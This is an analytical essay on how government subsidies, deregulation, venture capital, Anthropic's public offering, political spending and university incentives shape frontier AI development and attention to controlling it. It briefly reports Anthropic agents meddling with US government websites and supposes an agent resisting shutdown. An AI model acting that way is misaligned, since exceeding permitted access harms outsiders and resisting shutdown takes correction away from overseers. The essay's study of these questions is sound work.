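
AI developers need electricity and somewhere to build, and American officials consider the country slow at providing both. The Action Plan says that American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. It proposes exempting many data-centre projects from full environmental review, extending an existing fast track for permits to all eligible projects, and opening federal land to data centres and the power plants that supply them. It also proposes keeping power stations from closing too early. The White House lists an executive order on faster data-centre permits under the same date as the plan.

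Governments also support AI development less visibly, through tax law. A July 2025 law again lets American companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including servers, in the year they start using it. A profitable company that buys $1 billion of chips can cut that year's federal tax bill by $210 million, at the corporate rate of 21%. Without the law, it would get most of the deduction over the following years. The company can use the earlier savings to build more. Many states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. One is Virginia, which has nearly 500 data centres according to Denford and colleagues, though they attribute its lead to good fibre connections and its closeness to the federal government.

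None of this support depends on how carefully a developer tests its models. A developer that uses all its additional computing power to train a larger model gets the same tax relief as one that uses half of it to find out what its current model might do. Cheaper computing does not necessarily harm safety research, since the same chips can run safety experiments.

### The state as a shareholder

Britain's government has gone further by investing in British AI companies itself. Its Sovereign AI Fund, launched in April 2026, has £500 million to invest, usually £1 million to £10 million at a time. The fund also offers companies up to a million hours of processing time on public supercomputers, fast visas for foreign staff and help with selling to the government. A separate £282 million programme pays for shared resources such as datasets and automated laboratories. By July the fund had bought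 shares in four companies, including two that use AI to find medicines and materials and one that works on computing infrastructure.

The fourth company, Ineffable Intelligence, raises the control problem most directly. It wants to build systems that discover new knowledge by themselves instead of imitating human data. Its founder, David Silver, formerly led reinforcement learning work at Google DeepMind. If he succeeds, taxpayers will share the profit, and they also fund a safety institute that may have to judge what he has built. A government can honestly both own a company and inspect it, as governments do with airlines, but as a shareholder it loses money when it delays a product.

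The government's slogan was that Britain should be an "AI maker, not an AI taker". Hogarth had expressed much the same wish in 2018 to gain influence through ownership. The sums are modest. Some venture capitalists called the fund far too small and said that expensive electricity and slow grid connections hold British companies back more than a shortage of public capital does.

### Lighter rules

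In the United States, the administration has tried to reduce developers' legal risk. Its Action Plan recommends that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency, review the investigations it began under President Biden to make sure they do not advance "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". Each theory the agency drops means that developers have to pay for less of the harm they cause to outsiders.

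The states had meanwhile begun to write their own AI laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order against them, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which he said he had revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) explains that only Congress can override state laws, so the order works indirectly. According to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, it sets up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatens to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. The law firm ZwillGen added that the Commerce Department was to list such laws by March 2026, and that rules on bias testing, impact assessments and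 transparency were likely targets.

Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* (2025) lists child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the states' own purchases of AI as exceptions to the order. Five months earlier, the administration had written in its Action Plan that the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws that are not unduly restrictive.

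There is a respectable case for a single national standard, because fifty different laws are expensive to follow and the expense burdens small companies more than large ones. A national standard could also be stricter than most state laws, though the administration wants a "minimally burdensome" one. But if a court strikes down a state's transparency law before Congress has passed anything, developers in that state will have fewer duties, at least for a while. Rubin and colleagues expect legal obstacles, so the order may have more effect by making state legislators hesitate than by winning cases.

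### What the American plan offers for control

The Action Plan does address the control problem, in terms close to those its critics use. It concedes that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes the behaviour of any particular system hard to predict. It recommends a research programme on interpretability, control, and robustness against deliberate attack. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes this call for investment as central to the plan.

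The plan has 30 headings, of which about eight deal mainly with risks, including deepfakes in court, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Only one of the 30 names control as a research problem. Officials argue that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, so a research breakthrough would let the country use AI to its fullest potential. They value control as a way to deploy more AI. This may be a good reason to fund the research, and perhaps a more durable one than fear, but it favours work on the reliability of systems the armed forces want now over work on controlling systems that nobody has built.

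The programme that followed covers both. DARPA's *AI Forge* describes a forum of companies, universities and agencies, administered by a nonprofit, that will choose and fund university-led research. The agency received nearly 130 responses when it asked for ideas. Its partner, the NSF, lists groundwork for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems" among the aims. This was a considerable change from DARPA's 1983 plan, whose cost table had no heading for control. But DARPA gives no budget on the programme's page, so nobody can yet compare its funding with the billions for contracts and applied science.

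### China and the European Union

Chinese state support is larger. It is also harder to add up because central ministries, provinces, cities and state banks all provide some of it. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. In March officials announced a venture fund for AI, quantum technology and other fields that they hoped would attract nearly 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, over 20 years. These totals can overlap, since one state fund often invests through another.

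In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices in the economy by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. One might expect a country trying above all to build the most powerful system first to set goals for that system, though it could also keep such goals secret. In the American plan, officials similarly emphasize adoption, calling for a "try-first" culture across industry.

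In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI, mostly from private investors. The Commission set aside €20 billion of the total for "gigafactories", very large computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, to train the most capable models. Like the potential value of an American contract, the €200 billion is what the programme might reach if everyone involved did as the Commission hoped. The EU also regulates the frontier AI it subsidises, through a general AI law that places duties on developers of the most capable models.

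### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The focus of governments' meetings on AI also changed between 2023 and 2026. In November 2023 Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. At a second summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish the limits beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable.

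France called its meeting in Paris in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. Von der Leyen announced the €200 billion there, and President Macron presented €109 billion in planned private investment in France. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, for different reasons. The British government complained that the text was too vague on global governance and did too little about national security. A year later, India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which focused mainly on access to AI and its use in development.

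The word "safety" disappeared from the title after the first meeting, and much of the agenda turned to investment. This does not necessarily mean that governments had lost interest in the control problem. Each host chose an agenda that suited it, and poorer countries had good reasons to care more about getting the technology at all than about a machine that none of their companies could build. Technical work continued elsewhere, partly in safety institutes, and Bengio and colleagues published their second report just before the meeting in New Delhi. But after Bletchley, heads of government gave the control problem less of their limited personal attention.

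### The argument that a country must win

The US government's reason for most of these measures is that a rival must not build the most powerful AI systems first. In the most developed version of this argument, speed is a means to safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that a country well ahead could give up part of its lead to work on alignment at the critical moment, and could persuade other states to accept an international safety regime. If it slowed down unilaterally, a less careful government might build the most powerful systems, and the slowdown would have achieved nothing.

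*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that this reasoning helps create the danger it describes. At least in public, China is not obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The paper quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that American actors had created and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from subsidies and light regulation. If American officials keep saying that the winner will dominate the world, Chinese officials may decide that they have to race too.

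Roland's history of the 1980s makes this plausible, since Kahn had wanted his programme before Japan gave him a good argument for it. Still, Chinese leaders' public statements are weak evidence of their plans, and Rendall and colleagues cite a news report that people in China have begun to discuss superintelligence. China's funds and adoption targets are consistent with wanting wealth and military strength from AI, which is enough to worry its rivals. The US government has allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that it is in a race it must win.

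If China is racing, or soon will be, Aschenbrenner's argument depends on how large the American lead is and what happens to it. A country twelve months ahead might plan to use six of them for safety work, but if its hurry provokes its rival into closing the gap by eight months, only four remain. Its leaders must also be willing to stop and use the lead when the time comes. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. AI Forge and the voluntary accord on internal controls that the White House signed with six companies in September 2026 are some evidence against this view. But while officials have adopted Aschenbrenner's call for speed, none of the plan's 30 headings covers when the country should slow down, and the budgets set aside no money for doing so.

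A race can also change what officials consider an acceptable risk. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who compare the situation with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". If losing to a rival seems as bad as catastrophe, officials may accept a double-digit chance of losing control of the technology. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for scientists in the two countries to work together on safety and for the public to judge what is happening. One side might also attack the other to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage, but this danger seems more remote. Rendall and colleagues admit it is hard to imagine either nuclear power going to war over computer research, unless it saw the other's systems improving explosively.

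Defenders of speed reasonably argue that stopping would require everyone able to develop advanced AI to stop. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at AI with general human-level abilities, and several of the people behind them dismissed safety concerns. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind all of these groups, and inspectors would need intrusive powers to check that even the two signatories complied. Over time, better algorithms may also let people build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware. But most of those projects had far less money and far fewer chips than the leading American and Chinese companies, so for now an agreement between the two countries would cover most frontier development.

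People also disagree about what a country would gain by winning. If the first to build superintelligence gains lasting power over everyone else, a lead of a few months could decide the outcome. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University whom Liu cites, expects a long contest that favours the country that spreads AI most effectively through its economy. If he is right, a few months' lead matters much less than skills, infrastructure and the willingness of hospitals and factories to use AI. In the Action Plan, American officials list distrust as one reason such organisations adopt AI slowly. Careful testing could then help a country compete by building trust, which would remove much of the case for skipping it.

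Rendall and colleagues recommend joint research on AI safety as the measure most likely to work if more ambitious ones fail. It does not require either country to trust the other to stop, and it raises the chance that whoever wins the race will know how to keep control of the AI. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, so talk of a race has not made cooperation impossible. One difficulty with joint research is that some of what makes a system easier to control also makes it more useful, including to an army.

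## Venture capital, share offerings and political spending

Governments can make frontier AI cheaper and quicker to build, but private investors pay for most of it. How much those investors care about a developer's caution depends partly on how they make their money.

### How a venture fund earns money

A venture fund collects money from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, and typically has about ten years to invest it and return it with a profit. Its managers usually charge a yearly fee and keep about a fifth of the profit. The fund buys shares in young companies and earns little until it can sell those shares, either to another company or on the stock market. Most of these companies return less than the fund put in, so a few big successes have to make up for the rest, a pattern investors call the power law. PitchBook (2026), a private investment data firm, called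 the year's largest exits (sales that let early investors cash in) the greatest example of this pattern.

An invented example shows what this does to a fund's view of speed. The fund holds a $100 million stake in an AI company. If the company hurries, it has a 20% chance of returning 30 times the stake, or $3 billion. If it is careful, it is more likely to succeed, but a rival may take much of the market first, so it has a 30% chance of returning 10 times the stake, or $1 billion. In all other cases the fund gets nothing. Its expected returns are:

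$$\text{hurry: } 0.20 \times \$3\text{ billion} = \$600\text{ million}$$

$$\text{careful: } 0.30 \times \$1\text{ billion} = \$300\text{ million}$$

If hurrying also adds a 1% chance of $1 trillion in harm to other people, the expected harm is $10 billion, more than 30 times the extra $300 million that the fund expects to gain. The fund ignores this harm because it can lose only its $100 million. Shareholders don't normally have to pay a company's debts, and a company that owed $1 trillion in damages would go bankrupt long before it paid them. Even a 0.03% chance of the disaster would cancel out the extra gain, and nobody knows how to measure such a small probability for an AI system.

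A fund that owns many stakes has even less reason to fear failure. If it holds ten like this one, and the companies succeed or fail independently, it has an 89% chance of at least one success when all ten hurry, and one success triples the $1 billion it invested. If all ten are careful, the chance of at least one success rises to 97%, but a single success only returns the fund's money. The fund also has a deadline, which adds to the pressure. A company that needs fifteen years to become both safe and profitable is of little use to managers who have to repay their backers after ten.

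The example leaves out benefits to outsiders, which can also be very large. If the company's product would help to cure a disease, delay harms people who own no shares. The result also depends on the odds, because the fund too would prefer care if care raised the chance of success above 60%.

### Where the money went in 2026

Investors put $189 billion into start-ups worldwide in February 2026, according to figures from the data company Crunchbase reported in *February was the biggest month in venture history* (Lazarus, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the driverless taxi company Waymo took 83% of that money. *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (KPMG, 2026) puts the global total for the first quarter at $330.9 billion, while *State of Venture Q1’26* (CB Insights, 2026) puts it at $286 billion. The data providers differ over which deals count as venture capital.

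Four American companies each raised more than $10 billion that quarter, according to KPMG: OpenAI ($122 billion), Anthropic ($30.6 billion), Elon Musk's xAI ($20 billion) and Waymo ($16 billion). Their combined $188.6 billion was 57% of KPMG's total for the quarter and 66% of CB Insights'. The commonly quoted summary, that four companies received 65% of about $300 billion, is therefore roughly right. The number of deals fell from 10,097 in the previous quarter to 8,464, according to KPMG figures reported in Business Standard's *Global VC hits all time high* (2026).

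Investment slowed later in the year but stayed far above its 2025 level. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2’26* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second quarter. newmoney's *KPMG* (2026), Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) and National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026) give totals up to September. Kommersant uses CB Insights' data, and National Law Review uses Crunchbase's. The first-half figures below are the nine-month totals minus the third-quarter totals.

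| Data provider | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | $557 billion | $171 billion | $728 billion |
| CB Insights | $511 billion | $187 billion | $698 billion |
| Crunchbase | $520 billion | $159 billion | $679 billion |

Crunchbase originally reported $510 billion in global venture funding for the first half, with 43% going to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). The two companies received about a third of CB Insights' total for the nine months through September. In the United States, AI companies of all kinds received 86% of venture money in the first half, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026).

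These totals are a rough measure of investment in frontier AI. Waymo builds self-driving cars, and many of the other companies apply AI that others developed. Kommersant's list of the largest European deals of the third quarter includes $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club. But OpenAI and Anthropic raised enough to show where investors expect the biggest gains.

Much of the money probably came from outside ordinary venture funds. According to Business Standard, American venture funds raised $47.8 billion from their own backers in the first quarter, while OpenAI took in $122 billion. Large technology companies also invest in AI developers. The invented example fits them less well because they have no ten-year deadline, but they can profit both from a developer's shares and from selling it chips or computing time.

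Government spending also attracts private investment. At an event held by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz in San Francisco in October, a PitchBook research director said that the US government was allocating $13.5 billion of its $1 trillion defence budget to autonomous systems and AI. The director said this spending had drawn a record amount of capital into defence technology. Other speakers expected the government's hands-off approach to raise profits, AP reported.

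Investment flows show how strong the pressure to grow is, but not how it affected any decision, such as whether impatient investors led a board to cut short a test or release a model early. Board minutes or investment contracts might show that, but companies rarely publish them.

### What changes when a company goes public

In a private company, a fairly small group of investors own most of the shares and cannot easily sell them. Once the company lists on a stock exchange, almost anyone can buy shares, and the price changes all day. A falling price makes it more expensive to raise money and to keep employees paid partly in shares. The company must also publish its results every quarter and disclose much that outsiders could not see before.

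Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November. It sold its shares at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78. The offering raised about $81 billion, more than any before it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). Private sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia raised another $26 billion, bringing the total to more than $107 billion, and the company was worth about $1.5 trillion (WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026)). The shares ended the first day 17% higher.

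In the prospectus, Anthropic concedes much of what critics say about speed. It warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It adds that, because AI now helps with its own research, progress could outrun its "ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company wanted investors to fund a race towards greater autonomy while admitting that safety might not keep up.

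The 93 pages of risk factors are weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is. Companies that go public usually list everything that might go wrong, partly because investors find it harder to sue over a risk they were told about. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had played the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

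Anthropic's contracts also bear on its incentives. It has agreed to pay Musk's SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is running, which it expected in December (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026)). It also plans to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses what it has paid for. A *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes puts all such commitments at about $450 billion, while thezvi's own estimate is roughly $800 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out that most of Anthropic's income depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed.

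If Anthropic stopped selling for three months, it would still owe SpaceXAI about $9.3 billion, more than half of its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Delaying one new model would cost much less, because customers would keep paying for existing ones. Anthropic also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the offering. It could afford to wait quite a while, but its contracts give it a strong reason to keep growing.

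In thezvi's reading, Anthropic will let in outside evaluators on its own initiative, but it will slow frontier AI development, to let safety work keep up, only if the whole industry does. Its business plan relies on AI doing more of the work of building better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot achieve this.

Shareholders will have little power to change these plans in either direction. The founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members get no financial stake from it, elects most of the board, but thezvi writes that the founders and employees can together overrule it. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run, though they do get votes, which the founders can outvote.

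This protects the founders from shareholders who want faster releases, and also from any who want more caution. Unlike the venture fund in the example, a pension fund that owns part of every large company would bear some of the losses from a trillion-dollar disaster through its other shares, so it may want more caution. The founders also have their own money at stake, since they own about 10% of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

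OpenAI has not made comparable admissions to public investors, as it did not plan to go public until 2027. In October it told private investors that its growth had accelerated since the launch of its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, and that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to a Reuters source cited by The Paypers. OpenAI declined to comment.

### How far a public benefit corporation binds its directors

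Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters also state a public purpose. Delaware law, under which Anthropic is incorporated, requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the purpose in the charter.

The law does not set how much weight each should get. If directors delay a model for safety and shareholders complain about lost profit, the directors can point to the charter. But directors who release it quickly have almost the same protection. If they were well informed and had no conflict of interest, a court will accept any balance that a person of sound judgment could have approved.

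Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A person harmed by an AI system may be able to sue for damages under other laws, but cannot sue to make the directors give safety more weight.

Even Anthropic's stated purpose can be read as supporting fast development. Willison (2026) examined copies of its incorporation documents and found that the 2021 version referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions commit the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Because building advanced AI is now part of the public benefit, a director could argue in good faith that falling behind less careful rivals would betray that purpose. The company also warned investors that it could not assure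 them it would achieve its purpose.

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty to balance might lead some investors to discount the stock, and PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) treated Anthropic's governance as one of the main uncertainties in its value. The shares then sold for more than Anthropic had asked. Nobody can know what investors would have paid for an ordinary company with the same products, but the duty did not obviously lower the price. One possible reason is that investors did not expect it to cost them much.

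### Political spending

Regulation can lower the value of AI shares, so investors have a reason to influence it. Before the Anthropic offering, some investors were nervous about a regulatory crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Much of the money in American elections goes through super PACs (political action committees), which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigning but cannot give money directly to candidates.

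The best-known super PAC on the industry's side is Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI regulation. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI search company Perplexity. Using official filings, Pigman (2026) reported in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* that the group raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. It followed the example of Fairshake, a super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 against candidates sceptical of cryptocurrency.

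Leading the Future did much less well, and reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, just before the midterm elections. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, add that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI's staff, and that Conway reportedly regretted giving. By mid-October the group had spent $28.4 million and, with its affiliates, had more than $20 million left. Together these sums fall well short of $125 million, even after subtracting Brockman's $25 million. The difference may include overheads, transfers to other groups and unpaid pledges.

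Leading the Future's largest known target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who favours AI safety rules. The group spent $8.2 million opposing him, and he lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group also provided $200,000 in support to a congressman who had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

Groups that favour AI safeguards also got some of their money from the AI industry. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties who support safeguards. Hashim and Irwin list smaller sums for newer groups, including $4 million in spending by Tomorrow Together and $1.65 million in new donations to Guardrails Alliance. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the donors to such groups. Hashim and Irwin conclude that the safety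 coalition is willing to outspend Leading the Future. The sums they list are smaller than what Leading the Future has spent, but Public First Action can keep its donors anonymous, so there may be more money than is publicly known.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear to obtain rules that would favour it over competitors. Rules that are expensive to follow would hurt small competitors most, but Anthropic's largest rivals could also afford to comply, and its stance has lost it goodwill in Washington under Trump.

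The election spending is good evidence that some investors will pay to keep regulation light. It is also evidence that the spending may not work when many voters want more regulation and a company's employees object.

### Whether caution pays

Defenders of private investment argue that markets reward caution more than critics admit, since customers will not pay for AI systems they cannot trust. Customers react quickly to quality. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which thezvi considers slow for the company and blames largely on models that compared badly with its rivals'. But customers can only reward what they notice. A bank soon finds out whether an AI agent makes mistakes in its accounts, but it cannot easily tell whether the same agent would resist being shut down in some rare situation. Competition over quality also pushes developers to release the next model sooner.

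Incidents can cost developers a lot of money. Anthropic's prospectus says the company may need to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). The prospectus also warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and new regulation for all of them. Each company therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but less reason to spend money on its own precautions, because they also protect its rivals and cannot protect it from its rivals' incidents.

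In the example of the invented venture fund, even a ruinous incident may do little to reduce the incentive to hurry. Suppose the 1% disaster would also destroy the company, and would only happen in cases where the company would otherwise have succeeded. The fund's expected return from hurrying falls from $600 million to $570 million, which is still far more than the $300 million it expects from proceeding carefully.

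Anthropic's share price is consistent with this, though one offering is weak evidence. In early October, investors thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimate to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and lowered it again after technology shares fell in November. Anthropic had disclosed in October that its agents had meddled with US government websites, but The Paypers does not link either reduction to that disclosure. Investors may have thought such incidents would cost the company little, or they may have already included the risk in their estimates.

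Some critics told AP that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development in September, they seemed to be courting investors before their companies went public. If so, the two men believed that caution would appeal to investors.

Investors also fund safety directly. In the third quarter, more than one in three of the American cybersecurity start-ups that raised seed money (usually a company's first outside investment) worked on AI security, and most of those were building ways to secure AI agents (Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026)). Some of this work is relevant to the control problem because it limits what an agent can do. But seed deals are tiny compared with the billions that go to developers, and the start-ups need products they can sell soon.

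Larger sums go to companies that combine safety with the development of powerful AI. Safe Superintelligence, whose founders want to build a superintelligence that is safe from the start, raised $5 billion in the third quarter. The clearest case is Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI because they feared it was not on a path to develop AI safely. Investors' money allowed them to build a company that has real influence over how the industry treats safety and is also OpenAI's closest competitor.

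## How universities are rewarded for AI work

University endowments supply some of the money for venture capital, and university laboratories train many of the founders it funds. But a university does not have to make a profit, and a tenured professor is very hard to dismiss for working on something slow or unfashionable. Universities should therefore find it easier than companies to study control for its own sake. How much their researchers use this freedom depends on what universities, funders and other employers reward.

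### What a researcher and a university gain

Suppose a doctoral student finds a training method that raises a model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. She submits the result to one of the large AI conferences, which count for more than journals in this field. She also posts it online immediately, in case another group has the same idea. Reviewers can judge the paper fairly quickly because they can check whether the score went up. If the method works, other people use it and cite her.

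An AI researcher's citations help her get a university post and, about six years later, tenure. They also help her win grants, and her university takes a share of most grants for its overheads. If students want to learn about AI, the department can use their tuition to argue for hiring more AI researchers.

Technology companies also value conference papers. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses data on 150,000 computer science researchers. It compares researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. A publication raised the probability of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. Papers at AI conferences also predicted moves to top firms more strongly than moves to academic jobs. The same paper can therefore help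 a young researcher get a job at a university or at a company such as Google.

Companies also give universities money, equipment and computing time. Patents and start-up shares pay off less often, but the returns can be very large. Chesterman and Loy (2026) recall in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that Google's search method came from graduate work at Stanford, which patented it. Stanford licensed the patent to Google partly in return for shares, which the university later sold for about $336 million.

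Universities earn rewards for new results that other people can check and use. A more capable AI system is often such a result, so these rewards can speed up AI development, though nobody designed them to do so.

### How work on control compares

A researcher who claims to have made a model easier to correct has a harder time convincing reviewers, who must first agree on what counts as success and then on whether a result from today's models would hold for much more capable ones. The CoinRun researchers avoided the first problem by using a tiny game world in which anyone could see what the agent should have done. Control research also gives a university less to license, because it is hard to found a company on a proof that some safeguard fails, even though such a proof may be very valuable to the public.

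A shortage of computing power is another obstacle. Atlantic Council's *AI innovation* cites a Stanford report that academics with access to computing typically have between one and eight AI chips, while industry researchers may have thousands. An experiment that takes one day on 1,000 chips would take 125 days on eight, if it could run on eight at all. But the shortage affects capability research too, and probably more. A professor with eight chips cannot train a frontier model, but she can look for flaws in a smaller model that somebody else released. The shortage may push some academics towards testing and interpretability.

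Safety research can also earn many citations. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Using a language model to help, they classed 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities.

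Companies had the same advantage across generative AI as a whole. Strauss and colleagues divided each paper among its authors' institutions and found that universities had 3,578 papers with an average of 22 citations each, while companies had 1,527 papers with an average of 78. A university researcher who works on safety would therefore probably be cited less than company researchers even if she worked in another part of the field.

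The best-rewarded safety work tends to improve the product as well. Strauss and colleagues note that applied alignment research helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent. One OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions has about 13,000 citations, though it seems to be missing from Strauss and colleagues' data. There is no market yet for methods of stopping systems far more capable than any that exist.

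Strauss and colleagues found that safety made up 12% of the universities' papers and 16% of the companies'. If profit were the main reason for neglecting safety, one would expect the companies' share to be lower. But a company can publish its safety research and keep its best capability research secret, which raises safety's share of its published work. Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that both companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind.

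### Company money on campus

Critics have long worried that companies can influence university research by paying for it. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares large technology companies with the American tobacco industry, which set up a council to fund independent scientists. By 1986 the council claimed to have spent more than $130 million on research. Most of the money went to projects unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and those in charge rejected proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking.

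Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They found enough information about 149 of them, and 77 of those (52%) had at some time received a grant or award from a large technology company. When they also counted funding for graduate study and past jobs, including internships, the share with some financial tie rose to 84%. Among the 33 professors who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could trace, 58% had received company grants or awards and 97% had some tie.

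The 52% figure is uncertain because the websites of 118 professors did not give enough information about their funding. If none of them had received company money, the true share would be 29%, and if all of them had, it would be 73%. The share among ethics researchers was 58%, the same as among all AI professors with known funding, so companies do not seem to have singled out their potential critics. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that four elite departments are a poor guide to universities in general.

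They do not claim that technology companies set out to distort research, and they did not test whether professors with company money reached different conclusions from those without it. They worry that companies can influence research without giving orders, because professors will propose more of the kinds of projects that companies choose to fund. The clearest examples of pressure come from inside companies. Google's public relations staff told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". In December 2020 Timnit Gebru lost her job there after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) calls this a dismissal, while Google said she had resigned.

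Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and checked which funders their authors thanked. Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public and non-profit bodies funded about 51% of papers and companies about 10%. Authors may leave a funder out, and some companies publish elsewhere, so company influence is probably greater than the 10% suggests. Still, most of the acknowledged funders were not companies, and governments and foundations that want more work on control could ask for it.

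Of the company-funded papers published between 2018 and 2022, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. This may be because company money buys better equipment and more attention, or because companies choose researchers who were already likely to succeed. Either way, a dean who sees these figures has a reason to welcome company grants. Gnewuch and Ruas also found that the company-funded papers cited more recent work and fewer older papers than papers with no stated funding did. This is consistent with researchers being in a hurry, though their choice of topics could also explain it.

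Companies sponsor the conferences too. Abdalla and Abdalla found that every year since 2015, at least two of the top-tier sponsors of NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, had been big technology companies. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) notes that most studies of such sponsorship come from medicine and public health and are either qualitative or limited to a few sponsors. Few studies have examined whether sponsors affect which AI papers a conference accepts.

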